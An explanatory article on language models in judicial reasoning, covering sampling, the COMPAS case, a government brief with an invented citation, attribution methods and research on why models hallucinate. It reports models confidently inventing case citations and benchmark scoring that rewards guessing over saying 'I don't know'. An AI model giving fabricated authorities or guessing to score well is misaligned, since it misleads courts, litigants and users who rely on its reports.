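# Large language models in judicial reasoning: invented authorities, untraceable arguments and the audits open to courts

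## What happens when a court or lawyer asks a language model for law?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Lawyers and people who represent themselves use these models to find cases and draft arguments, and some judges use them to summarise filings or prepare written work. The technology is awkward for law because a legal argument depends on authorities that a reader can look up, and a judicial decision depends on reasons that a higher court can examine. A language model can produce fluent text in either form without consulting any authority.

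### How a model produces a sentence

Given the unfinished sentence "The court granted the motion to", a language model first splits it into tokens, which DC Courts' *AI Glossary* defines as the smallest units of text that a model processes (words, parts of words or single characters). It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the lists using the model's weights, the numbers that determine how input text becomes output text. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over a very large body of text until the model gives higher probability to the words that came next. Ordinary use does not change the weights.

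A language model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular passage. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) studies three models, one of which has 36 layers, and each layer produces a new list of activations for every token. Neither the weights nor the activations come with labels such as "motion" or "burden of proof".

At the top of the stack the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

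p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that the operator chooses. Suppose there are only three possible continuations, with scores of 3 for "dismiss", 2 for "compel" and 1 for "suppress". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of "dismiss" rises to about 87%. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the sentence and repeats the calculation for the next token. If it picks "compel", the text will probably go on to discuss discovery or arbitration, whereas "dismiss" would have led to the pleadings. An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, but the most likely continuation may still be wrong.

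*How Large Language Models Work*, Klapper's briefing for administrative law judges, explains that training compresses text into abstractions, which help with summary, translation and analogy, but that the model does not search as a database does. When a lawyer asks a model without a search tool for a case on point, it generates the case name, volume and page number token by token, as it does any other text, without looking anything up.

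Retrieval-augmented generation adds the missing search, in three steps:

1. The system takes the user's question and searches a document collection, such as a database of published opinions.
2. It places the passages it found in the model's input, next to the question.
3. The model writes an answer token by token, with those passages now among the text that shapes the probabilities.

Westlaw, Lexis and Fastcase all work this way, according to DC Courts. eDiscovery Today's *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative AI and LLMs* (2026) describes a guide for judges' chambers in which four American judges and a law professor recommend tools that constrain the model to retrieved primary sources. They say this helps with verification because the reader gets real documents to compare with the answer. However, the model still writes the answer using next-token probabilities, so the system can find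 the right case and still misdescribe it.

### Precedent, citations and reasons

In common-law countries such as the United States, courts treat earlier decisions as precedent. The decisions of a state's highest court bind that state's lower courts, while decisions from elsewhere can only persuade them. A case is authority only for its holding, the point of law that the court decided. A lawyer who cites it for something else misuses it, even if the words appear in the opinion.

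In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that a trial judge may consider a computer-generated risk score at sentencing, but may not use it to determine whether the offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may "consider" the score but not "rely" on it. A brief that cited *Loomis* as permission to set a prison term by the score would cite a real case for nearly the opposite of what it decided. Lawyers would call that a misrepresented authority, and it is harder to catch than a fabricated citation because a search for the case name succeeds.

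A legal citation tells readers where to find a decision. In "Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company, 102 F.4th 1208 (11th Cir. 2024)", 102 is the volume and F.4th is the reporter, the series of books that prints the decisions (here the Federal Reporter, fourth series). The case begins on page 1208. The parentheses give the court, the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the year. A pincite adds the exact page or paragraph of the cited passage. Wisconsin numbers its opinions and their paragraphs, so "2016 WI 68, ¶99" identifies the same paragraph of Loomis whichever publisher printed it. Anyone with a database can check in a minute or two whether a citation leads to a case and which case it is, but they have to read the case to see whether it supports the claim it is cited for.

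Judges owe the parties reasons as well as a result. In Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin repeated its rule that a trial judge errs by imposing a sentence "without the underpinnings of an explained judicial reasoning process". The appeal court reads what the trial judge said and checks whether the decision rested on facts in the record, applied the right law and avoided improper factors such as race, but it does not resentence the defendant. Justice Abrahamson added that an explanation also helps the defendant and the public understand why the court decided as it did.

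This form of review assumes that the written reasons are the ones that produced the decision. In *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the scientific manual that American federal judges consult, Baker and Hobart (2025) therefore tell judges to ask whether an algorithm, a human or both made any judicial decision, and whether the record documents this well enough for review and appeal.

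### Three kinds of legal machine

Long before ChatGPT, lawyers had computer systems that compared cases or scored defendants. These systems differ from language models, and from each other, in what an outsider can inspect.

| | Expert-written system (HYPO, CATO) | Statistical scoring tool (COMPAS) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Legal factors or similar features that a person assigns to the case | A set list of items about the defendant | Any text |
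| How the answer arises | Written rules for comparing cases | A formula that weighs the items | Calculation with learned weights, then sampling |
| What an auditor can inspect | Every factor, precedent and rule | The items, the scores and their record of accuracy | The input, the output and any retrieved documents; sometimes the weights and activations |

HYPO and CATO generate arguments about American trade-secret disputes. Kevin Ashley developed HYPO in the 1980s, and CATO succeeded it in the 1990s. HYPO describes each case along 13 dimensions, aspects that may affect who wins. CATO turns these dimensions into 26 factors, 13 for each side. According to *Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022), most dimensions were yes-or-no matters, but some need a threshold. For example, disclosures to outsiders trigger a factor that favours the defendant only if there are enough of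 them. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) lists the factors with their meanings and rationales. It gives "Plaintiff gave his property away" as the rationale for the factor that applies when a plaintiff disclosed product information in negotiations.

Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, works through an example. A plaintiff took security measures, and the defendant bribed an employee to get the secret. But the plaintiff had also told outsiders, and a competitor could have reverse-engineered the product. CATO's argument runs in three steps:

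- The plaintiff's side cites the decided case that shares the most factors. Here that is a case with the same security measures and the same disclosure to outsiders, which the plaintiff won after the defendant had used deception.
- The defendant's side distinguishes that case (nobody used deception this time, and reverse engineering was not possible there) or cites a counterexample, a case that the defendant won despite a bribe.
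- The plaintiff's side rebuts. Bribery and deception are both improper means, and the plaintiff in the counterexample had taken no security measures.

An auditor can read every move in this exchange and object to any of them. The weak point is the earlier step, in which a person decides which factors are present in a dispute. Bench-Capon warns that his own assignments are illustrations and that nobody should rely on them in court. The method is also laborious, since experts must write a new catalogue for each field of law.

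COMPAS, the risk tool in Loomis, used the defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting; he denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. All three scores were high, and the trial judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis objected that he could not contest the scores because the vendor, Northpointe, kept the tool's workings a trade secret.

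The Supreme Court of Wisconsin answered that the defendant could contest the information used to score him. The report on him listed 21 questions with their answers, including the number of times police had arrested him (12), and he could show that any answer was wrong. This protected him against clerical errors but gave him no way to argue that 12 arrests should count for less, because nobody outside the company knew how much they counted. The justices upheld the sentence but required future reports to warn judges of the tool's limits, including its secret weighting. Justice Abrahamson recalled that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and got few answers.

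Outsiders can test such a tool against what defendants later did because it uses a fixed set of inputs and produces a numerical score. Three studies evaluated the tool without needing its secret weights. New York's criminal justice agency found its accuracy satisfactory. ProPublica, a news organisation, analysed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as higher-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe disputed this finding. Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, whom Justice Abrahamson cited, matched the tool's predictive performance with a model that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests.

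Secrecy is only part of the problem with language models. Access to COMPAS's workings would show how much an arrest counts, but a language model's weights are billions of numbers that somebody must first interpret. Some companies keep their weights private. Anyone can download the models that Zhang and Ashley studied, yet they still describe the internal organisation of legal knowledge in such models as difficult to trace. In their example from CATO's catalogue, a model may connect a passage with reverse engineering because its activations capture the legally relevant fact that inspection would reveal the secret, or because of familiar wording or the commercial setting. The output can be the same in all these cases, so Zhang and Ashley searched the activations themselves for signals that match the 26 factors.

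### Who uses the answer

The harm a wrong answer does depends on who asked for it. When a party puts one in a filing, the opponent and the judge both have a chance to check it before the court acts on it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) recounts the case that made the problem famous in 2023, in which a lawyer's ChatGPT-written brief cited more than half a dozen precedents that did not exist. The court rejected the brief. But this protection depends on how well filings are checked, and an opponent without a lawyer may have no ready way to check them.

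When a judge uses a model for research or drafting, no opposing party is there to check the output. The parties see the text only once it is an order, and correcting it then takes a motion or an appeal. Judge Scott Schlegel of the Louisiana Court of Appeal, who co-wrote the guide for chambers, says in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that lawyers who make mistakes face sanctions, but "When judges do it, it becomes the law." It is unclear how many judges use the models. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that every participant in a National Center for State Courts survey did, but the survey covered judges already known as early adopters, and they found the models most useful for administrative work.

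Disclosure reduces the risk. In Snell, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", the word the insurance dispute depended on, and published his queries and the answers. He also reported that, when asked about "toboggan", the model gave only the sled and left out the knitted cap that the word means in some regions, as Corbo notes. Readers of the opinion can repeat the query and consult a dictionary, which they cannot do with an undisclosed draft.

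The risk is greatest when a model proposes who should win, which witness to believe or how long a sentence should be. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, the guide for chambers lists credibility findings and the weighing of evidence among the inappropriate uses, and summarising briefs and checking authorities among the promising ones. By contrast, Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act, which Corbo quotes, classes as high-risk any system meant to help judges research and interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. It exempts only ancillary tasks, such as anonymising decisions, and says a human must make the final decision.

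The European line has some merit, because research and deciding overlap. A summary of the evidence leaves some evidence out, and a draft order usually already contains a result. The trial judge in Loomis said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without the risk score, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin gave that statement weight in upholding the sentence. He may well have been right, but he had seen the score before he passed sentence, and no one could rerun the hearing without it to check.

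## Why can a generated argument not be traced to fixed inputs?

On 7 May 2026, lawyers for the United States government filed a brief in *Daghra v. Hinkley*, in the federal trial court for the Western District of Michigan. Immigration authorities were holding Izzeddin Daghra although an immigration judge had granted him release on a $35,000 bond, and he wanted the court to let him pay it. The lawyers answered that federal law bars courts from second-guessing such bond decisions. In support, they quoted a decision they cited as "Taylor v. Hott, 724 F. App'x 387, 392 (6th Cir. 2018)".

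F. App'x is a real reporter, the Federal Appendix, which printed decisions that the federal appeal courts had not selected for full publication. But the cited page, 387 of volume 724, falls within *Atkins v. CGI*, an arbitration case that starts on page 383, according to the 16 July order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Faults Federal Government Lawyer for Apparent AI Hallucination*. Judge Hala Jarbou found no Sixth Circuit case named Taylor v. Hott and no federal case containing the quoted words. She wrote that generative AI had "likely" produced the citation. This is an inference from the citation itself, since she mentions no admission by the lawyers and names no program. She imposed no sanction, though the docket reproduced in Habeas Dockets' *Daghra v. Hinkley* (2026) lists a notice about the government's "fictitious citations".

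### How a model could compose the citation

The table shows how a language model without a search tool could produce this string. It is a reconstruction, and real systems often split names and numbers into smaller tokens.

| Next piece | What could make it likely |
|---|---|
| Taylor | The sentence has just mentioned a Sixth Circuit decision, and "See" usually comes before a party's name. Taylor is a common surname. |
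| v. | These letters nearly always follow the first party's name. |
| Hott | The opposing party in a detention case is often an immigration official. One named Hott appears in *Guzman Chavez v. Hott*, a real detention case that the Fourth Circuit decided in 2019. |
| 724 F. App'x | A volume number and a reporter come next, and many Sixth Circuit decisions of the period are in this one. |
| 387, 392 | A first page and a slightly higher pincite usually follow the reporter. |
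| (6th Cir. 2018) | The sentence has already named the court, and the year has to suit the volume. |

Every piece fits the pieces before it. *Atkins* is itself a Sixth Circuit decision of 2018, so the volume, court and year of the invented case agree with one another. A model can learn that kind of agreement from thousands of genuine citations without storing any one of them. (Why it completes the pattern when it has no case to cite is a matter of how developers train and score models.)

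### One set of weights for all the documents

Someone who wants to know where "Hott" came from might hope to find the documents that put it there. The way models learn makes this difficult. Each step of training measures how badly the model predicted some text and adjusts every weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the prediction error grows as that weight increases, and the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The next piece of text changes the same weights again. By the end, each weight is its starting value plus a very long series of small adjustments. Those adjustments cannot be recovered from the total, just as someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 12 cannot tell whether they were 5 and 7 or 3 and 9. A log of all the adjustments would be of limited help, because each gradient also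 depends on how earlier documents changed the weights.

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle publishes the complete training data of its OLMo models, so the amount of data is known. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens used to train a model with about 32 billion weights, which is more than 140 tokens for every weight.

The activations are mixed too. A model has to represent many more concepts than it has numbers in a layer, so it can't give each concept its own number, such as one that rises whenever a passage concerns immigration detention. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how models fit the concepts in by superposition, where each concept is a pattern spread over many numbers and each number takes part in many patterns.

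In a toy layer with only two numbers, for example, "immigration" might be the pattern (1, 0), "arbitration" (−0.5, 0.87) and "insurance" (−0.5, −0.87). If the first number is −0.5, the passage could concern arbitration or insurance, and the second number is needed to tell which. If it concerns both, the patterns add up to (−1, 0), which looks like the opposite of immigration. The scheme works in practice because such collisions are uncommon, since most passages involve only a few of the concepts a model can represent.

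So an auditor who sees one number rise while the model writes "Hott" cannot read it as a sign of any particular concept. Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to try to separate the patterns. Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would show which concepts the model was using, but not which documents it had learned them from.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

Another approach would be to run the model again and observe it, but because the output is sampled, a second run would probably cite a different case. Suppose, with invented figures, that the six pieces in the table had probabilities of 2%, 99%, 3%, 5%, 0.5% and 90%. Multiplied together, they give this exact citation a chance of about one in seven million, even if the model was almost certain to write some citation at that point.

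The random choices made in sampling can be repeated if somebody recorded the seed, the number from which a program generates its sequence of random numbers. The same seed yields the same sequence. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed does not remove numerical differences in the calculation. These can change the output even at temperature zero, when the program always takes the highest-scoring token.

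The numerical differences begin with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a three-digit example in which 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250. Because of this rounding, the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

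Rounding would not make answers vary if the computer always added in the same order, and Thinking Machines Lab found that it usually does when the whole workload is the same. But servers process requests from several users together, in a batch, because this is faster. The size of the batch affects how the program divides up its sums, and it changes with the number of people using the service. So the answer a lawyer gets can depend on how busy the server was, although no text passes from one user to another. Some models send each token through only a few of their components, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that in these models other people's requests can also affect which components handle a token.

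To see how much this matters, the company gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, until the model gave Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, but the texts diverged further after that.

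Small differences change the model's choice of token only where the top two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model over 32,640 prediction steps, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 steps, and in all of them the scores of the top two tokens had been within 0.05 of each other, making the two almost equally probable. Such changes are rare at any one step, but an answer has many steps, and when they had a model write out solutions to school mathematics problems, batching changed at least one token in 53.8% of the answers. Near-ties seem likely in an invented surname or page number, since there is no actual case to make one candidate more probable than another, though neither experiment tested citations.

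Engineers can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical texts by using programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Its speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later cut the extra time to about 34%. Higher numerical precision also helps. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty moved from a 16-bit number format to a 32-bit one in a further test, the number of changed steps fell from 320 to zero, although *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cautions that higher precision comes with no guarantee.

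A court should be careful with a vendor's demonstration that its system is repeatable. The same small model was perfectly stable on inputs of 512 tokens, but at 256 tokens batching changed the scores in more than half of the steps. An exact re-run also needs the same model, software and type of chip, and *DiFR* notes that real services often mix these. Even a perfect re-run that reproduced "Taylor v. Hott" would prove only that the program can produce the citation. That is useful evidence if a lawyer denies having used such a program, but it would not identify the texts the citation was built from.

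### What training-data attribution can recover

Researchers have developed methods for linking an output to particular training documents. The ideal test would be to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the output became less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model:

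influence of document d on output q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

L is the prediction error. ∇L(d) lists its gradients for the document, one for each weight, and ∇L(q) lists them for the output. H describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for this. The score is high when the weight adjustment that helps the model predict the document would also make the output more likely.

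For a model with billions of weights, H would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers must approximate it. The theory also has weaknesses that more computing power would not fix. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, explain that the formula assumes training has settled at a point of lowest error, which developers rarely reach. Removing documents one at a time can also miss the effect they have as a group. This seems an especially serious problem for a string like "724 F. App'x". If ten thousand documents together taught the model the form of a citation, removing any one would change almost nothing, so each would score close to zero.

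The largest tests concern simple facts. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced thousands of facts, such as the country in which Carleton College is located, to passages in the 160 billion tokens of text used to train a model with 8 billion weights. They compared an influence method with BM25, an old formula that ranks documents by shared keywords. BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that affected the model. They tested this effect by training the model for one more step on each passage and measuring whether the answer became more probable. Many of the passages found by the influence method stated the fact, but others only raised the probability of common names or of the kind of answer such a question usually has. Passages that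 affected the model and passages that stated the fact matched more closely in larger models, so the mismatch may shrink further.

Other results are similarly mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases. Sindlinger and colleagues also trained small models with and without the sentences that carried a certain fact or grammatical feature, so they knew where the model had learned it. The highest-scoring documents were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or feature.

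A method of this kind, applied to Taylor v. Hott, might return Sixth Circuit citations, opinions on immigration bonds and captions with the name Hott. Those results would show something about how the model works, but none of the documents would be the source in a lawyer's sense, because none would report the case.

Text-matching tools avoid the difficult mathematics. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute offers for its own models, takes a finished answer and finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the rarest of these, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. The process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a short biography of Celine Dion, which breaks into several matching fragments, one ending in the middle of a song title.

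Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of the output, or as support or a citation for it. The method also depends on exact wording. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), it performed poorly on longer pieces of code with renamed variables, because each new name broke the match. The same problem would probably arise when a model paraphrases a legal argument and changes the party names.

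The lack of a match in the training data is a useful warning about a suspicious citation, but a genuine decision may also be missing from the data. A match can also mislead. News sites reporting on Judge Jarbou's order have printed "Taylor v. Hott" with its volume and page number. If a developer trains a future model on those pages, a text-matching tool will find the citation word for word.

The larger practical limit is access. Influence functions need the weights and the training data, and OLMoTrace needs all of the training data. Few companies that sell leading models publish the data, so an opposing party or a judge could not run either method without the vendor's cooperation. The user's side can keep a more modest record of the prompt, the model version, the settings and any documents that a search tool supplied.

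### What "emergent" means

People sometimes call a model's arguments "emergent", a word with several easily confused meanings. The plainest is behaviour that nobody programmed. No engineer wrote Taylor v. Hott or a rule telling a model to put a pincite after a page number.

The word can also refer to new combinations of learned material. Misra and Mahowald, whose work Sindlinger and colleagues summarise, removed all phrases of the type "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned to accept the construction, apparently from related phrases. If that is right, some outputs have no direct example in the training text for an attribution method to find. However, Oba and colleagues taught models invented words and found that the models learned a grammatical pattern from direct examples but failed to infer it from indirect ones.

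Another claim is that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collected tasks on which performance stayed near chance and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose a citation has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a correct citation about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token the figure is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%, so steady improvement on individual tokens produces a steep rise in the score.

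That reply weakened the original claim but did not refute it. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models performed at chance until their prediction error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Abrupt changes also occur while a single model is being trained. Sawant and Krejčí describe induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text and that form quite suddenly. The dispute matters little to a court trying to trace an argument, because an ability that developed gradually is just as hard to link to particular documents as one that appeared suddenly.

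### Provenance and validity

Judge Jarbou checked the citation without needing any of these methods. She looked up the page and searched for the case name and the quotation. This tested the citation's validity, meaning whether it leads to a decision that supports the point. She could do that without knowing its provenance, including which program the lawyers had used, if any.

Another federal judge did the same in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) excerpts. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein ordered a lawyer to describe in detail how she had drafted two briefs with invented cases. She described her "typical" process but never explained where the citations came from, and he fined her $2,500 anyway. He identified fabricated citations using tests that anyone with a legal database can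 repeat, and he did not count real cases cited with a wrong page number.

A legal point can be correct even when the authority cited for it is invented. Courts may well lack power to reweigh the evidence behind an immigration judge's bond decision, and real cases may support that view. Judge Jarbou did not decide the question. Law & Crime's *'Nonexistent case law'* reports that she pressed the government in June to explain why it was still holding Daghra, and that the case became moot when the government reinstated the bond. If she had needed to rule, she would have had to look for real authority, because the invented citation provided none.

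A novel argument is harder to check because there is no single record to look up. One step in CATO's trade-secret example treats bribery like deception because both are improper means. When an advocate first draws such a comparison, no decision contains it. A judge can check whether the cases on each side exist and what they held, but deciding whether the similarity matters more than the differences and whether the result fits the rest of the law takes judgment. Knowing who or what first thought of the comparison does not answer those questions. Courts do not ask human advocates where their ideas came from either, and the federal rules on court filings expressly allow serious arguments for extending or changing the law.

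Novelty becomes a defect when a lawyer presents a new argument as an established one. The government's lawyers wrote that the Sixth Circuit "has reiterated" a rule in Taylor v. Hott, which was false if the court never did so. If they had instead argued that the court should adopt the rule and given their reasons, they could have used a language model's text without misleading anyone. They would still have needed to disclose binding decisions against them, and to understand the argument well enough to answer questions about it, since a model's later explanation may not describe how it produced the text.

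Judges differ from advocates because appeal courts treat a judge's written reasons as the ones that decided the case. If a model supplied the reasoning and the judge only signed the order, the order could cite real cases accurately and still mislead the appeal court about how the judge reached the decision.

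## Why do models invent authorities?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai wrote "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, at Carnegie Mellon in 2002. DeepSeek gave one about algebraic methods, at Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave one about learning to play games, at MIT in 2007. None of the chatbots had searched the web. Each answer had the usual parts of a dissertation reference, and they fit Kalai's field, much as the volume, court and year fit one another in "Taylor v. Hott".

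Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They blame both stages of a model's training. In pretraining, a "base model" learns to predict a very large body of text, and it will produce some false statements even if every training document is true. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant but fails to remove these errors because the usual tests reward guessing.

### Writing truly is at least as hard as sorting true from false

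The argument about pretraining compares writing with a task that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. A program receives a stack of plausible statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random, and has to sort them. Any language model can do this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise to reject it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

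err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the stack that the rule sorts wrongly.
- |V| is the number of valid statements. The ratio |V|/|E| is usually tiny, since a case begins on one page and not on hundreds of others.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text that they make up.

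The proof covers both possible sorting mistakes. If the rule accepts false statements, the model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so if the rule accepts a tenth of all false statements, the model must generate them more than a tenth of the time. If the rule rejects true statements, the model gives them very little probability although they occur in the training text. A calibrated model gives all the rejected statements, true and false together, the same total probability as the training text does, so the probability missing from the true ones must go to false ones. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the stack.

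Suppose a case could begin on any of 1,000 pages and the model has no information about which. It gives each page a probability of 1/1,000, just below the threshold of 1/999, so the rule rejects every page, including the right one. The rule therefore misclassifies every true statement and no false ones, so err_iiv is 0.5. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/999, or about 0.999, and the model will name a wrong page 999 times in 1,000.

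A base model that wrote only "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text very badly, and pretraining would correct that. Pretraining also tends to keep the gap δ small, because a model with a large gap could reduce its prediction error just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

Some errors have simpler causes. A model may repeat mistakes in its training text, or it may be poorly suited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, while a related model that spells the word out letter by letter counted correctly.

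### Cases that appear only once

Sorting fails most often on arbitrary facts, which no pattern allows anyone to work out. Nothing about the parties in *Atkins v. CGI* indicates that the report of the case starts on page 383. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out questions and "I don't know" answers. The newer bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

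err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. The third term allows for chance and is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion.

Facts that a model has seen only once matter because their number helps estimate how much it has not seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 citations drawn at random from briefs, and 200 of them are to cases that come up only once. Having so many of these suggests that there are many more cases outside the sample. Turing's estimate is that the next citation has about a 20% chance of being to a case the reader has not seen.

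Case law probably contains many such facts. Briefs, opinions and articles repeatedly cite a leading Supreme Court case, while an unpublished order on one immigrant's bond may appear in a single database. On this theory, models should cite leading cases correctly and invent citations mostly for obscure ones. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) offers some evidence that models retain much well-cited law. Given only a case's citation and five possible holdings, the strongest language model chose the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

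A holding is more predictable than a page number because it follows partly from the facts and the law. A model may therefore guess the holding of an unfamiliar case correctly, or it may state the expected holding when the court decided something else.

### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. But developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model's best guess at a citation has a 30% chance of being right. Answering scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, answering scores 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8 on average, so abstaining is better. The table gives the average score for answering at other levels of confidence.

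| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Without a penalty, even a wild guess is worth making. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t), which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

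The way a benchmark scores wrong answers can have a large effect on its ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 30, one answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets nine right. The second model wins by 79 points to 70, despite giving 21 false answers. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, it would score 16. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know".

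They want the main benchmarks to state a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers in each question, as some school exams do. They think separate hallucination tests would not be enough, because a model that did well on those by abstaining would still score worse on the benchmarks that get the most attention.

Guessing raises these scores by simple arithmetic, but it is less certain that the scores cause models to guess. Developers plausibly train for the benchmarks customers use to compare them, but the paper's evidence is a survey of benchmarks, not an experiment in which a model trained under different scoring invented less.

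### How familiarity can switch off a refusal

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that makes chatbots decline some questions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, found circuits in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and determine whether the model answers or says it doesn't know. By default, the model declines an unfamiliar question. Features that respond to a known name suppress this default, and IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that they sometimes do so wrongly, so the model answers even though it lacks the fact.

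Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller models that anyone can download. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, to look for features active for only one group. One feature responded to Michael Jordan and LeBron James, and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

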